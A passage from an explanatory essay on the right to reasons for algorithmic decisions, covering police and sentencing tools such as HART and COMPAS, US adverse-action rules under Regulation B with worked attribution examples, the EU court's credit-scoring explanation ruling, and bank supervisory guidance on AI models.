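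The main alternative to such a right is to test a model's accuracy and leave the final decision to a person. Oswald and colleagues write that HART could only support officers, who had information it lacked, and they warn against holding algorithms to an ideal standard that people don't meet either. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, HART's developer Geoffrey Barnes describes the model's complexity as an advantage because no human mind could combine so many facts at once. In a report that Thompson quotes, Barnes also argues that each officer follows different rules, while HART applies the same ones to everyone. The Wisconsin court likewise noted that many criminal justice decisions have depended on a judge's intuition.

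The evidence on accuracy only weakly supports this position. HART was right 62.8 per cent of the time in the 2013 test and 53.8 per cent in a later trial, compared with 52.2 per cent for custody officers. HART had three possible answers, so Fair Trials is unfair to call the later figure no better than flipping a coin, but calling everyone "moderate" would have been right about 48 per cent of the time in 2013. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of its accuracy there.

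Human discretion is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Oswald and colleagues report that officers and HART agreed in only 55.5 per cent of cases, but the officers made those forecasts without seeing HART's, so the figure doesn't show whether they would have overruled it.

The comparison with judges is harder to answer, because the reasons people give for a decision may not be why they made it. But a judge has to state reasons, and a higher court can overturn the sentence if those reasons are improper. Oswald and Urwin cite an English ruling, known as Doody, that the Home Secretary had to explain his reasoning when he set minimum terms for life prisoners. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a secret formula in sentencing, but Oswald and Urwin think the UK Supreme Court would be unlikely to. They also want police forces to be able to explain how each factor affected the outcome, but interactions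 between factors make that standard hard for a random forest like HART to meet.

R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* disagrees with the argument, which it attributes to Levey and Hagemann, that transparency rules would not work for machine learning and would harm companies. If publishing a black box explains nothing, that is a reason to require a model that people can read rather than keep the black box secret.

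The commercial objection is more relevant to COMPAS, but courts can order a company to show its software to the defence and forbid anyone to pass it on. Wexler reports that the maker of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA, already gives defendants access to the code on such terms. She also reports that the program's developer attributes its success to training and support rather than secrecy. When a federal judge made New York City disclose the code of its own forensic program to one defendant, expert witnesses soon found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

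## Reasons owed to borrowers

Borrowers have a stronger legal claim to reasons than the defendants in Wisconsin and Durham had. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In 2025 the European Union's highest court held that people have a right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment. Lenders must meet these duties even if their models are complicated, but they have considerable freedom in choosing which reasons to give.

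### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Regulation B that implements it, give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough, and neither is a reference to the lender's internal policies. The regulation's official commentary adds some rules for scoring models:

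- The reasons must be factors that the model actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" will do.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help her.
- The lender must "disclose the actual reasons for denial" even if she cannot see what they have to do with credit, a passage that CDIA, the trade association for credit bureaus, reproduces. The commentary's own example is the age of a car.

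The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars applying these rules to complex models. In the 2022 circular, it said that lenders owe specific reasons even when their algorithms make those reasons difficult to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if its reasons do not accurately and specifically describe why they refused.

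The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with other guidance, for a total of 67 documents that day according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB gave three grounds: it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It also said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but it did not single out either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

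The statute, the regulation and the commentary still apply, so a lender that uses a complex model owes applicants the same reasons as before. The CFPB is less likely to act if the reasons are poor, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators share some of its powers, as the notice points out, and applicants can sue.

Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) calls a later rule, published on 22 April 2026, the most significant change to the regulation since it began. The rule effectively ends liability under the Act for "disparate impact", which means harming a protected group through a practice that appears neutral. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for particular groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons.

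### From a score to a letter

Suppose a lender uses a points table with four features and approves anyone with at least 110 points out of 180. An applicant scores 95 and is rejected. The lender's rejection letters always give two reasons, and to choose them, the lender has to decide what to compare her points on each feature with.

| Feature | Her points | Below the maximum | Below the average of all applicants | Below the average of those who just passed |
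|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 42 | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| Card balances | 28 | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Time in current job | 13 | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 95 | 85 | 37 | 17 |

The commentary to Regulation B approves the comparisons in the last two columns, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. If the lender compares her with all applicants, the main reasons are her payment record and card balances. If it compares her with people who just passed, the main reasons are her time in the job and card balances, and her payment record falls from first to last. A letter based on either comparison would be accurate and apparently lawful. Measuring her shortfall from the maximum would put her credit history first. Neither of the two comparisons does this, so the lender would find a letter based on that method harder to defend.

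Under the law, the principal reasons for a refusal are the factors that counted most against the applicant, so identifying them is a matter of attribution. They are neither sufficient reasons nor a special kind of contrastive reason. Each of the four features is a contrastive reason by itself, because raising it to its maximum would get her the loan. The four are a sufficient reason only together, because no smaller set of them guarantees the refusal.

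The answer may not tell her how to get a loan. If her time in the job and her card balances matched the averages for people who barely passed, she would gain 12 points and reach 107, and the lender would still refuse her.

Boosted trees and neural networks have no points table, so lenders can use attribution scores instead. Shapley values are a natural extension of the older method. For a points table, each feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the reference group's average, so these values match the last two columns but with the opposite sign.

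Suppose the lender replaces its table with boosted trees that use six features and score her at 97 on the same scale. The average applicant scores 132, and TreeSHAP divides the 35-point gap as follows.

| Feature | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 |
| Time in current job | 7 |
| Length of credit history | 6 |
| Balance on main card | 4 |
| Balance on store card | 4 |
| Number of cards near their limit | 4 |

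If the lender treats the six features separately, the letter cites missed payments and time in the job as the reasons. If the lender first adds up the points for the three features about card balances, they total 12, and the letter cites card balances and missed payments instead. Whoever chooses the groups therefore helps decide which reasons the borrower is given. A model with hundreds of overlapping features needs some grouping, because a letter about the balance on one store card would tell her little.

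Other choices can also change the letter:

- The reference group matters as much as it did for the points table.
- TreeSHAP explains the score, while the letter is about the refusal, and a feature can count for more in one than in the other.
- Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, so a letter based on them could break the rule that reasons must be factors the model scored.
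- For a neural network, software usually estimates the values from samples. An error of little more than one point would be enough to swap time in the job with length of credit history.
- An equally accurate model from another training run might refuse her for different reasons.
- Someone has to put the result into words. The CFPB's sample form offers "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be wrong for this applicant because the model never compared her balances with her income.

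In 2022, FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University tested explanation tools on lending models. They built models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks, and compared tools from seven companies with open-source methods. Some tools reliably found features that mattered to refusals, even for the complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people chose and used the tools. These findings are encouraging for lenders that must comply with Regulation B while using complex models, but they don't assure an applicant that her own lender chose well.

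A lender can partly check the reasons in its letters by changing the features it named to the values of a typical approved applicant, running the model again and seeing how far the score moves. This takes two runs of the model and would expose a reason that had no effect, but it would not show whether another feature mattered more.

### The European right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had judged that she could not be trusted to pay. When CK asked how it had reached this result, the firm said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her showed that she had very good credit.

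An Austrian court ruled that the firm had not given CK enough information to understand the score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done its duty. CK challenged that decision, and a Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand so that the person can give their point of view and contest the decision.

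An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the firm to hand over much more, including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

The Court of Justice took another view of meaningful information. It held that a firm cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. That is plainly right for a 500-tree forest but less so for a short points table, which many applicants could read. The court also held that complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining, so a lender cannot answer that its network is too complicated.

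They suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Using the points table above, the lender could tell the applicant that it would have approved her if her card balances had earned 43 points instead of 28. It could just as truthfully say that it would have approved her with 57 points for her payment record, 27 for her credit history or 28 for her time in the job. The judgment does not specify which change a firm must report, so a lender could comply by choosing the one least likely to provoke a challenge, unless a court asked for more.

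The firm had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In Eric Loomis's case, by contrast, no judge examined the COMPAS weights. The Court of Justice's ruling still doesn't guarantee that CK can check the explanation herself, since the authority may withhold part of the evidence from her. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it is up to the national court to settle the dispute.

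The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score counts as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender makes the final refusal. The right may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the case and treats the score as one fact among many.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that someone makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. A person whom such a decision significantly harms can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it would mainly be useful to borrowers when a human made the decision with a model's help.

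The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Article 86 covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so postponing the rules would in effect postpone this right too.

### What bank supervisors want to know

Banks also have to explain their models to supervisors. Examiners usually care more about whether a model is sound and under control than about why it refused one person. The main American text on this was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

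The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability only once, in a passage on checking whether a model's design is sound. According to the passage, evaluating the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, while in others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This makes sense for boosted trees, since no economic theory justifies each of their several thousand tests. But because the guidance presents interpretability as one option among several, a bank could compare its forest with a simpler model, find that the two perform similarly, and never work out a reason for any single prediction.

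The guidance is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Regulation B is therefore the binding rule on the reasons owed to applicants. According to the guidance, a bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or method. It still owes reasons to the people it refuses, so it has to get them from the seller or work them out by running the model.

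SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC, which supervises national banks, addressed them on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its examiners. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers, and it calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order from September. According to a note in the framework, it is more applicable to generative systems and agents, while other models come under the April guidance (OCC, 2026). A language model that reads loan files would therefore fall mainly under the framework, while the boosted trees that produce the score would come under the April guidance.

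The OCC argues that examiners need the framework because AI is novel and banks keep putting it to new uses. It expects AI with adequate controls to strengthen risk management, lower costs and widen access to financial services. It wants examiners to focus on what could happen if a system fails rather than on how sophisticated the system is. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks, which need not use it to assess themselves.

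Explainability has a small role in the OCC's supervisory framework. It is one of nine factors that a bank could consider when classifying a system's risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework also states that a system's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain but do not change the bank's legal obligations.

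Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this is far too little. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports its three main complaints:

- The framework does not deal with the risk that a model rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason.
- It omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks.
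- It is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a lender could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain why an AI model denied an applicant credit.

The first complaint seems fair if it means that examiners get no standard for judging an explanation. It would be unfair to conclude that the OCC overlooked the problem, or that banks may now refuse people without giving reasons, which Regulation B still forbids. On the other two complaints, Morrison Foerster's summary partly supports each side. It describes a governance component under which the board and senior management "may" set an appetite for AI risk and name the executives responsible, so it covers the board, but only as an option. That also fits awkwardly with the statement elsewhere that banks do not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk.

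Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Lenders are already formally required to provide much of that explanation. The audits would add more, because an applicant given two reasons in a letter cannot tell whether a different reference group or grouping of features would have produced two others.

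### Proxies and state law

Reasons can also reveal discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, as postcodes can for race. The article adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on where the lender got her rental history. If it came from a consumer report, the lender has to name the company that supplied it.

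A letter that gives "rental history" as a reason would satisfy Regulation B if that was the actual reason, but it wouldn't show whether the feature stood in for race. Finding that out requires comparing many applicants. Since the April 2026 rule, such a comparison is less useful under the federal Act, because evidence of unequal results is no longer enough to prove a violation. Such evidence still counts in many states. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites new rules on disparate impact in New Jersey and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

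Colorado takes a different approach, starting from the data. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. In early December the state's Department of Law adopted rules that expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

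This would help the applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment, because she could see the entry and have it removed. A letter under Regulation B might not mention the missed payment if the lender compared her with people who barely passed, since payment record ranked last in that comparison. But seeing her data would not tell her how much each entry counted, and Loomis had the same problem. With both the letter and the data, a borrower in Colorado could find a wrong entry and ask the lender to run the model again, and the new score would show her how much the error had lowered her score.
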